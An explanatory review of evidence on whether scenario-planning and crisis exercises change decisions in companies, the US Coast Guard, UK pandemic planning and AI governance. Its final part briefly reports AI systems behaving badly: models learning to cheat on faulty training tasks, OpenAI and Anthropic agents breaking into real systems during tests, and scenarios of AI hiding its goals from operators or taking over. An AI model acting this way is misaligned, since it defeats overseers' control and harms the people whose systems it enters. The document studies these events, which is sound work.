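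At the 2006 retreat, the leaders set these aside and wrote their own alternatives, again based on destinations in space. Even so, González and Heracleous report that people began to take up the integrator idea in discussions during and after the retreat. González and Heracleous think this led to the later alliances and the post of chief technologist.

Choosing outsiders to write the scenarios may have both produced the idea and delayed its acceptance. Outsiders could more easily imagine a centre that no longer dominated human spaceflight, but the leaders had little reason to defend scenarios they hadn't helped to write.

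The study is an autoethnography, in which a researcher analyses events partly from personal experience. A long career inside NASA could give a researcher access to conversations that outsiders would never hear. But hindsight could bias the account, because someone who knows that the centre later worked with private companies will more easily remember the conversations that suggested it would than the many that came to nothing.

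The centre also had other reasons to change. In January 2004, before the exercise, President Bush announced that the Space Shuttle would retire, which threatened much of the centre's work. NASA appointed an agency-wide chief technologist in 2010, so it matters whether Johnson created its own post before or after that. Researchers could compare Johnson with the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which also worked on the Shuttle. If Marshall formed similar alliances at about the same time without these scenarios, the scenarios would explain little of the change at Johnson. The case for them would be much stronger if Johnson acted years before Marshall and had already used the team's ideas in its planning documents.

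Whether an exercise seems to have succeeded also depends on when researchers check. At the end of 2006, the NASA exercise would have seemed as unsuccessful as the one at Beta Co, and a researcher who returned to Beta Co ten years later might have found delayed benefits there too. But if supporters can wait indefinitely for a benefit, no exercise will ever count as a failure. Researchers should therefore decide beforehand which changes would count as success and when to check for them.

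### Scenarios written for investors

Some exercises don't affect strategy because the company runs them mainly to satisfy a reporting requirement. Belinda Wade and others (2026; also summarized by Chermack and colleagues) studied 24 large Australian companies in six sectors exposed to climate change and found that many treated climate scenarios as "box-ticking". The companies assumed different amounts of warming and used different data, so investors could not easily compare their scenarios.

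This freedom lets a company choose a future that suits it. For example, one coal port might assume that the world will keep burning coal and report that its strategy is sound, while a neighbouring port assumes rapid cuts in emissions and reports that it must find new cargo. Both can truthfully say that they have tested their strategy against climate scenarios. Some companies also leave much of the work to consultants, and Wade and colleagues argue that the companies' own staff may learn less as a result.

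The researchers analysed public reports, which are better evidence of what companies disclose than of what they decide. A mining company might cancel a project because of its scenarios and keep the reason secret from competitors. Another might claim that its scenarios prompted a sale it had already agreed to. The study doesn't show that compulsory exercises influence strategy less than voluntary ones, because the researchers didn't compare the two.

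Wade and colleagues propose six questions for managers about the scenarios' purpose, audience, methods, numbers, assumptions and link to decisions. A company could make the link to decisions easy to check by naming a pending decision before it writes the scenarios, then recording what it would have chosen without them.

### Can managers look too far ahead?

Scenario planning might also distract managers from current problems. *Scenario Planning, Strategic Practice and Top Management Team Hyperopia* describes "Defenserve", a British engineering firm that served the armed forces. The researchers spent 18 months in 2010 and 2011 at a site with about 1,200 employees. Its top managers were experienced scenario planners with clear views of futures 5 to 50 years away, but they knew little about daily operations and couldn't agree on goals for the next two years. More than 80 percent of the site's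 strategic initiatives over the previous decade had failed, and staffing costs were an estimated 25 percent over budget.

The researchers call this hyperopia, or long-sightedness. They suspect a vicious circle in which an excessive interest in the distant future leads managers to rely on scenarios, which then increase that interest. But they say their study can't show which came first. The site had many other problems that could explain its results. Its managers were autocratic, rarely dealt with ordinary staff and changed jobs every two or three years. Long government contracts had also protected them from the consequences of their mistakes.

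Defenserve's managers may also have been using scenarios badly. The researchers describe the futures the managers discussed as desirable, and the managers' outlook as optimistic. Contrasting scenarios should include some in which the government cuts defence spending, as it did in 2010.

The researchers compare Defenserve with British Aluminium, which built a smelter in Scotland because of optimistic estimates of what nuclear electricity would cost. The power station was late, electricity was expensive, and the smelter closed after ten years. The researchers don't show that the company used formal scenario planning, and if anything, the case suggests that its managers needed a scenario in which the power station was late.

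### Which parts of an exercise matter?

Frith and Tapinos tried to work out which features of an exercise change participants' thinking, and under what conditions. They began with four publications on the outcomes of scenario planning, searched for more evidence and added reflections from three workshops that Frith ran for the English National Health Service (NHS). Their theory lists eight conditions, such as leaders' support and enough time, and 15 mechanisms, the processes that are supposed to change people's minds.

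At the ferry company, for example, the chief executive's support might make a manager feel safe enough to point out that everyone is assuming there will be no bridge. Her colleagues might then notice that they have no good reason to assume it. If the chief executive punishes disagreement, managers in the same workshop might politely stay silent.

Frith and Tapinos think only four of the 15 mechanisms are intrinsic to scenario planning. Three are memorable stories, contrasts between scenarios, and working through the consequences of a choice. The fourth is the conjunction fallacy, which makes detailed stories seem too likely, so one distinctive way scenarios change minds is by misleading people. Other planning tools generally include the other 11 mechanisms, so a company might get much of the benefit from a well-run strategy meeting.

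The evidence behind the theory is thin. Many of its parts come from experienced practitioners' advice. The researchers found no further support for two of the original conditions, that participants face uncertainty and that the company repeats the process. Frith used the theory to design the NHS workshops, then treated participants' comments as evidence for it. The questionnaire also used statements that invited agreement, such as one saying that detailed analysis had helped the participant see things differently.

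One comment did count against the theory that people gain more from building scenarios than from using ready-made ones. Participants at a workshop with ready-made scenarios didn't think building their own would have been more valuable. They had tried only one version, so this isn't strong evidence either. Frith and Tapinos conclude that they can't name a set of components that every exercise needs.

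### Would decision analysis help?

Scenario exercises can give managers a richer picture of the future without helping them choose what to do. In a 2001 article that Chermack and colleagues cite, Paul Goodwin and George Wright proposed combining scenarios with decision analysis, a set of methods that break a choice into its options, possible results and goals, then compare the options systematically.

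It might have helped at Beta Co, where the exercise ended without a robust alternative. Suppose a similar company needs to earn at least 40 million euros over the next ten years to satisfy its owners. These results are invented and are in millions of euros.

| Option | New technology arrives late | New technology arrives early |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 90 | 10 |
| Diversify | 50 | 30 |

Neither option is robust, because both earn less than 40 million if the technology arrives early, but the managers still have to choose one. If *q* is the chance of early arrival, carrying on earns 90 − 80*q* million on average and diversifying earns 50 − 20*q* million. Carrying on is better on average when *q* is below two thirds. If managers kept the old strategy because they thought the chance was about half, what looked like avoidance might have been a sensible decision.

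Han Smit and Thras Moraitis similarly argue, in Chermack and colleagues' summary, that scenarios often lack the numerical detail needed to set a bid or time a large investment, while mathematical models are usually too technical for executives. They combine the two in a method that also accounts for competitors' reactions, and apply it to an airport expansion and a mining company's acquisitions.

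Such applications show that the combination is feasible, but not that managers who use it choose better or are more likely to act. Calculations can also make a bad plan more convincing. Alpha-a's prospectus, for example, was full of numbers, many of which came from the customer that wanted the units. Researchers could test the combination by randomly assigning management teams to a decision analysis or an ordinary discussion of the same length after a scenario workshop, then comparing how many teams reach a decision and how well their reasons support it.

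### How good is the evidence for each condition?

In this table, "fair" means at least one controlled experiment supports the condition. "Weak" means the support comes from a few cases or indirect evidence, and "very weak" means it comes mostly from advice or argument.

| Proposed condition for success | Main evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Managers can see a believable alternative | Healey and Hodgkinson's experiment; the contrast between Beta Co and CBC | Fair, though only in a game |
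| The chief executive is willing to change course | Failures at Beta Co and Alpha-a; NASA may be an exception | Weak |
| Managers aren't already avoiding the decision | Interviews at Beta Co and CBC | Weak |
| People feel safe to disagree | Beta Co; comments from NHS participants | Weak |
| An outsider challenges the team | CBC; at NASA, leaders at first rejected the outsiders' work | Weak |
| Managers build the scenarios themselves | Experiments with students, none of which isolates this feature | Weak |
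| The exercise concerns a specific decision | Vague climate reports; Alpha-a had a decision and still failed | Very weak |
| Participants have varied backgrounds | General research on groups; one NHS participant's comment | Very weak |
| The company repeats the process | Research on other strategy workshops; Defenserve used scenarios often and did badly | Very weak |
| Managers also use decision analysis | Reasoned arguments and worked applications | Very weak |

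Some of these conditions can conflict. A team of outsiders may have better ideas than the leaders, but the leaders may be more committed to scenarios they have written themselves. CBC's exercise combined the two by having an outsider question the managers before they built their own scenarios. Researchers could compare this order with others.

These conditions may also help a bad idea win acceptance. Shell's managers invested in nuclear power based on their planners' work, and the company lost money.

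The failures at Beta Co and Alpha-a suggest a simple precaution. Before the first workshop, a facilitator could privately ask the chief executive what finding would change the plan and what the company might do instead. If no finding would change the plan, the exercise is probably not worth paying for. If the chief executive can't name any alternatives, the facilitator should spend much of the exercise looking for some.

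## What have governments gained from scenario exercises?

A facilitator can ask a company's chief executive what finding would change the plan, but in government there may be no single person to ask. If the ferry in the earlier example were a public service, the transport ministry might order the ship with the treasury's money, a regional council might set the fares, and parliament would decide whether to build the bridge. An election could replace most of the people making these decisions before the ship arrived.

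Success is also harder to define in government. A public ferry has to get nurses to the mainland in January, keep the subsidy down and cut emissions, and its profit doesn't measure any of these. Ministers have to answer to voters for choices that company managers can make quietly. A minister who paid for an option to buy a second ship and never used the option might have to explain to parliament why the money wasn't wasted.

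### Deciding differently or talking differently

A scenario exercise can influence policy directly, by changing a decision, or indirectly, by raising an issue or changing how people see it. The ministry would be making direct use of the scenarios if they led it to order the small ship. Indirect use includes agenda setting, which means raising an issue, as when scenarios prompt members of parliament to ask how islanders without cars would travel once a bridge had put the ferry out of business.

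Indirect use may matter more than a single altered decision, but it is much easier to claim. Almost any topic a government studies will eventually come up in a speech. A researcher could count how often parliament discussed the island's transport before and after the exercise, then do the same for a similar island that had no such exercise.

The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009) reviews 52 works that evaluate scenarios or compare ways of using them. RAND researchers wrote it for the agency and found "little compelling evidence" for the large claims people often make about the method. The study of two British industries was the only one they found that measured the performance of scenario users. They found no study that had gone back to organizations years later to test thoroughly whether scenarios had led them to robust strategies.

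Two works in the review show why direct use is difficult in government. In one, researchers sat in on more than 20 meetings of a scenario project at the Netherlands Institute for Spatial Research. The project team had chosen two driving forces to organize its scenarios, as the ferry managers did, but most of the outside groups it consulted rejected the idea that only two mattered. With no chief executive to settle the question, the team never agreed on what the two forces were for and published several documents that treated them differently.

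In the other, managers, technical staff and elected officials at a water agency in Southern California compared three ways of presenting the risks of climate change. They found ordinary scenarios the easiest to understand and explain to decision makers, but said these gave them less of the information they needed for planning. They learned most from scenarios that analysts had derived by computer, but found these the hardest to explain. (One of the computer method's developers also worked on the review.) A government may therefore have to choose between scenarios that are easy to explain in a public debate and scenarios that help its engineers pick a plan.

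Axel Volkery and Teresa Ribeiro reached similar conclusions in a 2009 journal article on scenario planning in public policy. They found that most government exercises were ad hoc, that governments used them mainly indirectly, and that the evidence on their effects was slim. Volkery managed the European Environment Agency's review and Ribeiro guided its publication, so their article isn't independent confirmation. But both worked for an agency that promotes scenarios, so they had little reason to understate the evidence.

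Later studies cover how governments organize this work more than what it achieves. *Strategic Foresight in the Federal Government* reports interviews with people involved in foresight at 19 American agencies, who knew their methods well but had an interest in seeing the work continue. A 2021 study for Britain's Government Office for Science used interviews and published sources to describe how eight countries build long-term thinking into policy. In *Using scenarios for environmental, nature and spatial planning policy* (2019), the PBL Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency, which publishes scenarios itself, says that the Dutch use them in national water management. Most countries don't use scenarios this regularly, but regular use doesn't show whether the scenarios changed decisions, such as how high to build dikes.

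### The Coast Guard before and after September 2001

The longest-running American example comes from the US Coast Guard. In 1998 its leaders worried that it was neglecting long-term problems, so they hired a consulting firm to help write five scenarios for 2020, in a project called Long View. The project went against the Coast Guard's habits, because it had always promoted people for reacting well in emergencies.

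Participants in the U.S. Coast Guard's programme developed strategies for each of five scenarios and kept those that would be useful, or at least harmless, in all five. The best known of these strategies is maritime domain awareness, which means collecting and sharing information about everything happening at sea that could affect the country. In its own history of the programme, the Coast Guard (2013) says this idea took shape two years before the attacks of September 11, 2001. Several of the scenarios described serious terrorist threats on American soil.

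The service did little with most of this work before the attacks. Long View had no link to the budget, and planners took up its strategies unevenly. After the attacks, the Coast Guard kept reservists on duty far longer than they had expected and pushed some boats and crews beyond their limits. A team that reviewed Long View in 2002 judged its scenarios broadly sound but noted that none had centered on a long period of terrorism. According to the Coast Guard's history, the strategies would have left the service better prepared if it had carried them out decisively. That may be true, but it is a claim about what the exercise could have achieved.

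In 2003 the Coast Guard began again with new scenarios, under the name Project Evergreen. It has repeated the process about every four years since, to match the term of its head, the Commandant. The first round also had little immediate effect. One senior officer said "we didn't quite have the courage" to follow the group's own judgement. By the second round, which began in 2007, many admirals had attended an earlier workshop, and senior leaders were much more supportive.

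*Learning from the Future* (Scoblic, 2020), a doctoral thesis that includes a qualitative study of Evergreen, gives the most sympathetic outside account. It concludes that the exercises helped the Coast Guard both plan for the distant future and act in the present. In a later report, *Strategic Foresight in U.S. Agencies*, Scoblic argues that officials avoid the long term partly because they don't know how to think about something so uncertain. Scenarios gave Coast Guard leaders a way to think about it, so they did it more often. This would be an indirect benefit. Participants are well placed to notice it, but less able to say what the service would have done without the exercises.

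Scoblic admits that the return on such exercises is hard to measure, but says that even sceptics saw value in them and that they cost little. The low cost is a strong argument for running them. The Coast Guard spends about $12 billion a year. If a four-year round of Evergreen cost $5 million including staff time (an invented figure), it would pay for itself by saving one dollar in every 9,600 the service spent over those four years. Nobody could detect an improvement that small in the service's results, or an equally small loss, for example from officers preparing for a threat that never comes.

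### Would the Coast Guard have changed anyway?

Many of the changes that supporters credit to the exercises have other plausible causes. In an interview with The Business of Government, Evergreen's manager said the programme had helped prompt the Coast Guard's cybersecurity strategy, but acknowledged the service's polar work came first. The National Academy of Public Administration, which advises American agencies on management, lists benefits of Evergreen without testing whether it caused them.

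| Change | Link to the exercises | Other explanation or difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Maritime domain awareness | Long View developed it by 1999 | A national commission had already proposed wider information sharing, and the 2001 attacks made the need obvious |
| A new group of deployable forces, ordered in 2006 | The first Evergreen round recommended it | Five years of overstretched crews and Hurricane Katrina pointed the same way |
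| A more flexible personnel system | Long View and Evergreen both encouraged it | In 2012 an Evergreen workshop still found the system "too brittle" |
| A cybersecurity strategy | Evergreen's manager says it helped prompt leaders to act | The US military had set up a cyber command by 2010 |

The way Evergreen selects strategies adds to this problem. A strategy that suits every scenario, such as working more closely with other agencies, is often one that a sensible organization would adopt anyway. The first round produced 11 strategies. If each independently had a 50 percent chance of being adopted in some form without Evergreen, the chance that at least three were adopted would be 97 percent. A supporter could then list three successes even if the report had influenced no decisions.

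More specific recommendations are easier to trace. When the Coast Guard's Miami district used two Evergreen scenarios to consider Cuba's future, participants suggested that the district might need a career track for foreign affairs officers. A researcher could check whether the district had already planned one and whether other districts also created one.

*The Coast Guard* (2022), a report from the Washington research institute CNAS, is much less favourable than Scoblic. It quotes a 2020 RAND study which found that the Coast Guard's strategy and planning "generally lack obvious connections" to structured foresight, and that Evergreen had no robust link to budgeting. Scoblic and RAND may both be right, because an exercise can affect how people think and act, which Scoblic studied, without much effect on how plans and budgets are made, which RAND studied.

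The Coast Guard's ships are the clearest example of this gap. In the late 1990s, around the time of Long View, the service began a huge programme to replace its ageing fleet. It planned the new ships for a workload that left out many aspects of port and maritime security, although several of its own scenarios included terrorist threats. In 2002 the Coast Guard asked RAND whether the planned fleet could handle the increased workload after the September 11 attacks, and RAND found that it would meet only about 60 percent of the estimated needs. By 2010 the service had held scenario exercises for more than a decade without fixing its problems in buying equipment and managing officers' careers, and Congress forced it to change how it did both.

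The CNAS report also scores eight Coast Guard strategy documents for signs of strategic thinking. They average about 2 points out of 15, while a planning document by the head of the Marine Corps gets all 15. This comparison is weaker than it looks because one person did the scoring, and she chose the Marine Corps because it had recently made radical changes. The low scores suggest that Evergreen hadn't taught the people who wrote those documents to explain where the Coast Guard was going, but they can't show whether the documents would have been worse without Evergreen.

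The US Air Force would make a better comparison, because the same attacks affected it. According to *Foresight in the Federal Government*, a supplement to the interviews at 19 agencies, the Air Force had thorough long-range planning in the late 1990s but focused on short-term operations for about a decade after 2001. The Coast Guard kept its scenarios. Researchers could compare how well each service's purchases in those years suited its later needs, although the Air Force was also fighting two wars.

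The Coast Guard could run a fairer test by choosing four of its nine districts at random for a scenario workshop and giving the other five an ordinary planning meeting. Independent judges could then rate how much each district's plans improved. If the workshops made no difference, there would be only a 1 in 126 chance that all four workshop districts improved more than any of the other five.

The programme has come closer to such a test by using games. RAND's *Paratus Futurum*, published in 2024, describes games in which players carried out different strategies in the same future several times. This showed which difficulties kept coming up. In the second year, players didn't learn what kind of future they were in until partway through. The researchers say the first games helped the new Commandant, Linda Fagan, develop a strategy that might last beyond her four-year term. However, they were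 assessing their own games, and a new administration removed Fagan in January 2025, well before her term was up.

Other agencies have similar problems with turnover. *Foresight in the Federal Government* (First Branch Forecast, 2020), which summarizes the interviews at 19 agencies, notes that a change of leaders can weaken support for foresight. Evergreen survived the Commandant's removal. In August 2025 it released reports on space, Antarctica, the seabed and hostile acts short of war, according to *How the Coast Guard is planning for the 2040s and beyond* (Shapiro, 2025). The effect of these reports on decisions will depend on leaders who may not have asked for them.

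### What happened to the lessons of Exercise Cygnus?

Pandemic planning is a harder test because the emergency came soon after the exercise, and a public inquiry then examined the records. In October 2016, more than 950 people from British government departments, the health service and local authorities took part in Exercise Cygnus. They spent three days responding to an imaginary influenza pandemic in its seventh week, which could make up to half the population ill and kill between 200,000 and 400,000 people.

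Cygnus simulated one emergency rather than a set of contrasting scenarios. It could test whether existing plans were adequate for severe influenza, but it gave participants no reason to ask whether influenza was the right disease to plan for. Its results are therefore evidence about whether governments act on lessons from exercises, and only indirectly about scenario planning.

The exercise succeeded at finding weaknesses. The official report concluded that Britain's plans and capabilities were not sufficient for a severe pandemic and listed 22 detailed lessons. One concern was that hospitals planned to free beds by moving patients into social care, which might not be able to look after them.

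The government acted on some of the lessons. Officials drafted emergency legislation for an influenza pandemic, and their draft became a basis for the Coronavirus Act, which parliament passed within a week in March 2020. Direct use like this is much easier to trace than a change in mental models. But officials counted only eight of the 22 lessons as complete by June 2020, and the weakness in social care remained when hospitals began to discharge patients into care homes.

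Baroness Hallett, who chairs the official COVID-19 inquiry, published her first report in July 2024. She found that the government had failed to act sufficiently on its exercises and had paused some of the work to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. Officials may have had good reasons to move staff to a problem with a fixed date. Still, any government will usually have something more urgent to do than prepare for a pandemic that may not come for 20 years, so lessons from exercises need someone whose job is to keep working on them.

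The 22 lessons concerned influenza, so carrying out all of them would not have fully prepared Britain for Covid-19. The inquiry found that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Britain's main strategy, from 2011, was based on the assumption that the government could do little to stop the disease from spreading, so it included little on mass testing, contact tracing or lockdowns.

A set of scenarios might have exposed that assumption. Planners could have compared an influenza that spreads too fast to contain with a coronavirus that people can pass on before they feel ill, then checked which parts of the strategy worked for both. However, the government already had some of this information from Exercise Alice, which health officials held in February 2016, eight months before Cygnus. The exercise simulated an outbreak of the coronavirus that causes Middle East respiratory syndrome.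 Participants asked for a study of quarantine and self-isolation and for better ways to track infected people's contacts. At the start of 2020, Britain still had no system that could manage quarantine or track contacts on a national scale.

A lack of imagination only partly explains the failure. Officials had considered both diseases within a year, but they didn't use the second to question a strategy designed for the first. A scenario workshop could have made that comparison routine, but its findings would have gone to the same departments that had not fully acted on most of the lessons from Cygnus.

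Hallett recommended a nationwide pandemic exercise at least every three years. She also wanted the government to publish each exercise's findings within three months and a plan for acting on them within six. The government did not publish the Cygnus report until October 2020. Publication makes it harder for ministers to ignore a lesson, although it might also tempt them to commission easier exercises.

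### Could governments use other people's scenarios?

When COVID-19 arrived, consulting firms and research institutes quickly published scenarios of how the pandemic might develop and what the world might look like afterwards. A ministry with no time for workshops could download these instead. In a 2022 article, Megan Crawford and George Wright evaluated the content of these mass-produced scenarios and the process used to develop them.

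The development process matters because readers can't easily judge it from a finished story. Four scenarios might be based on months of interviews or on one afternoon's discussion among colleagues at one firm. A company that sells advice on remote working may also readily imagine futures in which everybody works remotely.

Even well-made scenarios may be much less useful to policymakers who did not help develop them. The European Environment Agency's reviewers found that benefits such as greater awareness often come more from developing scenarios than from reading the published results. They recommended involving policymakers in the process, especially at the start and the end. The evidence for this is limited, and participants' comments at the health service workshop described earlier suggested the opposite.

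A quality rating doesn't show how much these scenarios helped, because a minister could ignore an excellent set or order masks in time after reading a crude one. Researchers could find health ministries that cited a published set before making a dated decision, then compare them with ministries that faced the same infection rates without scenarios. They could also check whether each set included the main developments of the next two years, such as effective vaccines before the end of 2020 and new variants that spread despite them. A set that left out both would have been a poor basis for deciding how many vaccines to order.

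## What should be expected of scenario exercises about AI?

Officials can also download scenarios about artificial intelligence. Researchers have held exercises in which officials act out an AI crisis, sometimes with staff from the companies that build the most capable systems, such as OpenAI. These scenarios have reached some powerful people, but there is much less evidence that they changed anyone's decisions. When OpenAI and its rival Anthropic paused some of their work in 2026, both companies gave reasons other than the scenarios.

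### Does reading an AI scenario change people's minds?

The best-known AI scenario is *AI 2027*, which a small non-profit, the AI Futures Project, published in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors describe how AI systems could take over the work of AI research and become far more capable than people within a few years. In one of the scenario's two endings, the leading American company races ahead with a system it can't trust, and the system eventually wipes out humanity. In the other, the company slows down and keeps control of its AI.

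Scenario planning normally involves several contrasting futures, but these two endings share the same rapid progress up to 2027. Neither would help a minister plan for a stall in progress.

*AI 2027* has certainly reached people. According to SHRM, an association for human resources staff, the project has led a related exercise for more than 200 people, including policymakers. In May 2025, US Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat of the New York Times that he had read the scenario. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. Admirers of the scenario think it remarkable that a vice president took the question seriously. Critics reply that his argument about China was one Washington had been making for years. To show that the scenario had influence, someone would need to know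 what Vance thought before he read it, or identify a policy that changed because of it.

A before-and-after survey gives some idea of how much a single event can change people's views on AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on 89 people who attended a Harvard event about existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster). Their average estimate of that risk from AI rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and the share who felt "very" or "completely" confident rose from 17 to 28 percent. The event wasn't a scenario exercise, and 57 percent of those surveyed already put the risk at 40 percent or more beforehand. The increase in confidence is also a little worrying, because people can't have learned much from one event about how the next few decades will go.

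Short written scenarios may do less. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a survey in which researchers randomly assigned Americans to read that experts expected AI to threaten many jobs by 2026, 2030 or 2060. People who read the earliest date were not significantly more alarmed than those who read the later ones. The random assignment makes this better evidence than the Harvard survey, but it tests only whether the date matters, and participants read a paragraph rather than a detailed story.

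Readers may respond more to a story they have helped to write. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested an AI system that helps people write about their own lives under a future policy. In two randomized experiments, with 1,007 and 894 people, they compared using the system with reading an expert's account of the same future and with writing about something unrelated. Writing a personal story made the risk feel closer by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations compared with reading the expert's account, and by 0.80 and 0.90 compared with unrelated writing. These results imply that reading the expert's account made the risk feel closer by about 0.44 and 0.52 compared with unrelated writing, a little over half the effect of writing a personal story.

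The topics were science funding and satellite security, and the result could differ for AI. It also concerns how close a risk feels, and making a risk feel closer won't improve the judgement of someone who already overestimates it. Tetlock's experts became less accurate after they imagined futures in detail.

### What do official scenarios and crisis exercises achieve?

*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British Government Office for Science, contains five scenarios. They range from "Slow Burn", in which progress slows and AI causes less disruption than expected, to "Take-Off", in which AI outperforms experts at almost everything and hides its real goals from its operators. The office built the original set in 2023 with the help of more than 70 experts. It defined two extremes for each of five uncertainties, which gave 32 combinations. Its staff removed the implausible ones, and experts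 voted on the remaining 13 to pick five.

This exercise is much closer to scenario planning than *AI 2027* is. Its scenarios leave out any new British policy so that officials can test their own policies against them. The office gives no probabilities. It also says the real future may mix several of the scenarios, so officials can't check their judgement by giving each scenario a probability and seeing whether the total is 100%. They could do this for the three rates of progress behind the scenarios, since by 2030 progress will have slowed, continued at its current pace or accelerated.

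The government's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, writes in the foreword that departments have used the earlier scenarios to stress-test policies. This shows that the scenarios were used as well as circulated, but a department can test a policy against five futures without changing it. The office could learn more by asking each department to record its preferred policy before and after the test, with the reason for any change.

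In a tabletop crisis exercise, people talk through their response to an invented emergency, often playing roles more senior than their own. Crisis exercises usually cover one emergency, as Exercise Cygnus did, so they are better for testing plans than for choosing a strategy.

Several of these have involved senior people:

- Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, describe sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members.
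- Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, report on ten American exercises with 119 participants, who dealt with a pandemic caused by an AI-generated virus.
- Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, an earlier report in the same series, cover four exercises in which rogue AI agents, programs that act on their own, launch a global cyberattack.
- Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes a simulation in which participants had ambiguous intelligence about a laboratory that might have lost control of its AI.

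Scenario exercises about AI produce recommendations, which show what participants thought at the end of the session. A recommendation to improve contact with AI laboratories, for example, is useful if nobody had thought of it before. But an official who already favoured it would have written the same recommendation, and she may have forgotten it by the following month.

The policy document most clearly linked to an AI exercise is a playbook on how companies and governments should share information, which CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, published in January 2025. It followed two exercises. In the first, which part of CISA hosted in June 2024, more than 50 people, including staff from OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia, spent four hours at Microsoft's offices in Virginia responding to a simulated AI security incident, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI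 attack simulation* (2024). After the second, CISA promised in *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* to put the lessons into the playbook.

This is direct use, although CISA might have written much the same playbook without the exercises. A researcher could check by comparing drafts from before and after each session. AI companies have had real security incidents since then, so she could also ask whether they followed the playbook and whether it saved them time.

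### What happens when people play an AI race?

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed account of exercises that include AI companies. In it, three facilitators look back on 43 games of Intelligence Rising that they ran between 2020 and 2024, including four for AI companies. Four teams play two governments and two technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policies and decides which AI research to fund, without knowing what the other teams are doing. The facilitator then decides what happens.

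The facilitators say that players' beliefs can change a lot, and that players become more willing to discuss drastic change from AI, more aware of cybersecurity and more humble about strategy. They acknowledge that these are only impressions from talking to players during and just after the games. Their recall may also be patchy, because they filled in a record for only 17 of the 43 games. *Intelligence Rising*, a page from CSER, the Cambridge research centre where one of the facilitators works, says that players answer surveys before and after the game. Those surveys would be far more useful than the facilitators' impressions, particularly with a comparison group.

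The players' choices are more discouraging. Many players knew about the dangers of AI, and those playing AI companies often spoke about safety. Yet no team ever delayed releasing its most powerful AI because of an immediate safety concern, even though the facilitator explicitly offered this choice in almost every game. Players may have behaved as real companies would under pressure from rivals. They may also have simply wanted to win, since later versions of the game have victory conditions and mistakes in the game don't hurt anyone.

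The same facilitators report that the games often went better when players paused AI development earlier. This is weak evidence about real pauses, because the facilitators decided how each action turned out. They also made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality, so that players would conclude it might surprise them. They later thought the faster pace had been more realistic, but because they designed the game to convey that message, it isn't a neutral test of whether the message is true.

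### Did scenarios lead to the laboratories' pauses in 2026?

In the summer of 2026, the two companies slowed down some of their work, the kind of decision that AI scenario writers hope to influence. As with Shell's decisions, scenarios deserve credit only if they came before the decisions and affected them. The table gives the companies' published reasons. Reinforcement learning is training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds.

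| Decision | When | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic freezes changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month | April | Staff couldn't keep up with faulty tasks, some of which taught models to cheat |
| Anthropic moves about 150 product engineers to security and related work | From April | Its exposure was growing faster than its defences |
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks | Summer | Its agents had broken into another company, Hugging Face, during a test |
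| Anthropic pauses tests of hacking ability and some training | Summer | Its own models had broken into real systems, and OpenAI had disclosed its incident |
| OpenAI delays parts of its work on a new model, Astra | August | Tests suggested that the model might be extremely good at hacking |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) names the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra as the two developments that added urgency to the company's safety work. An earlier OpenAI post, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), bases the company's conclusion about Astra on internal tests and experts' assessments. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published in September, cites the incident, tests and new safeguards to explain the two-week pause and later restart of a large training run, and doesn't mention any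 scenario exercise.

Neither does Anthropic's main account, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The "simulated scenarios" it describes are test situations for the company's models, and its managers didn't use them to plan. The dates also fit Anthropic's explanation. According to a letter from US Representative Casar's office, the company began to review its test records on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure.

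A post about an incident will naturally focus on the incident, so the companies may have left out earlier scenario exercises. A private exercise a year earlier could have helped managers recognize the danger and act within days. But without a dated record of such an exercise, the scenarios deserve no credit for these pauses.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a 2023 policy that specifies which capabilities require which safeguards, is a stronger case for imagination. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required the company to slow down until it had the right safeguards. To write the framework, OpenAI had to imagine a model that could attack well-defended systems on its own, years before it had one. This preparation seems to have influenced a decision. But the framework is a contingency plan for a particular danger, which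 a company can write without comparing several futures.

Anthropic's security work in April is another possible example, because the company says it acted after "having seen where agentic AI use was heading". But its staff seem to have been following a trend they could already observe. The work also didn't properly cover tests by outside organizations, where the July incidents came from. According to the congressional letter, the earliest incident happened in April and nobody noticed for about three months. In a later post, Anthropic says its pre-release checks on models had not led it to expect such serious misbehaviour either.

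A scenario exercise might have exposed this gap by prompting someone to ask what would happen if a model reached the internet during an outside test, and who would notice. The question is easy to think of now, but we don't know whether managers would have asked it in March or acted on the answer.

### Which of the earlier findings apply to AI?

At the ocean port, experts who changed their minds tended to move towards whatever suited the one scenario they had just studied. The same probably applies to readers of *AI 2027*, who also get one vivid future and mostly don't go on to study alternatives. The size of the effect may differ, because the port's experts discussed their scenario and used it to score investments, while many readers of a long document only skim it.

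A long story can also seem more likely than it should. If a reader thinks each of ten steps towards a disaster is 90 percent likely once the previous steps have happened, she should give the whole sequence about a 35 percent chance. She may well give it a much higher chance if every step seems almost certain as she reads it. Official sets of scenarios have the same problem if a busy official reads only the most dramatic one.

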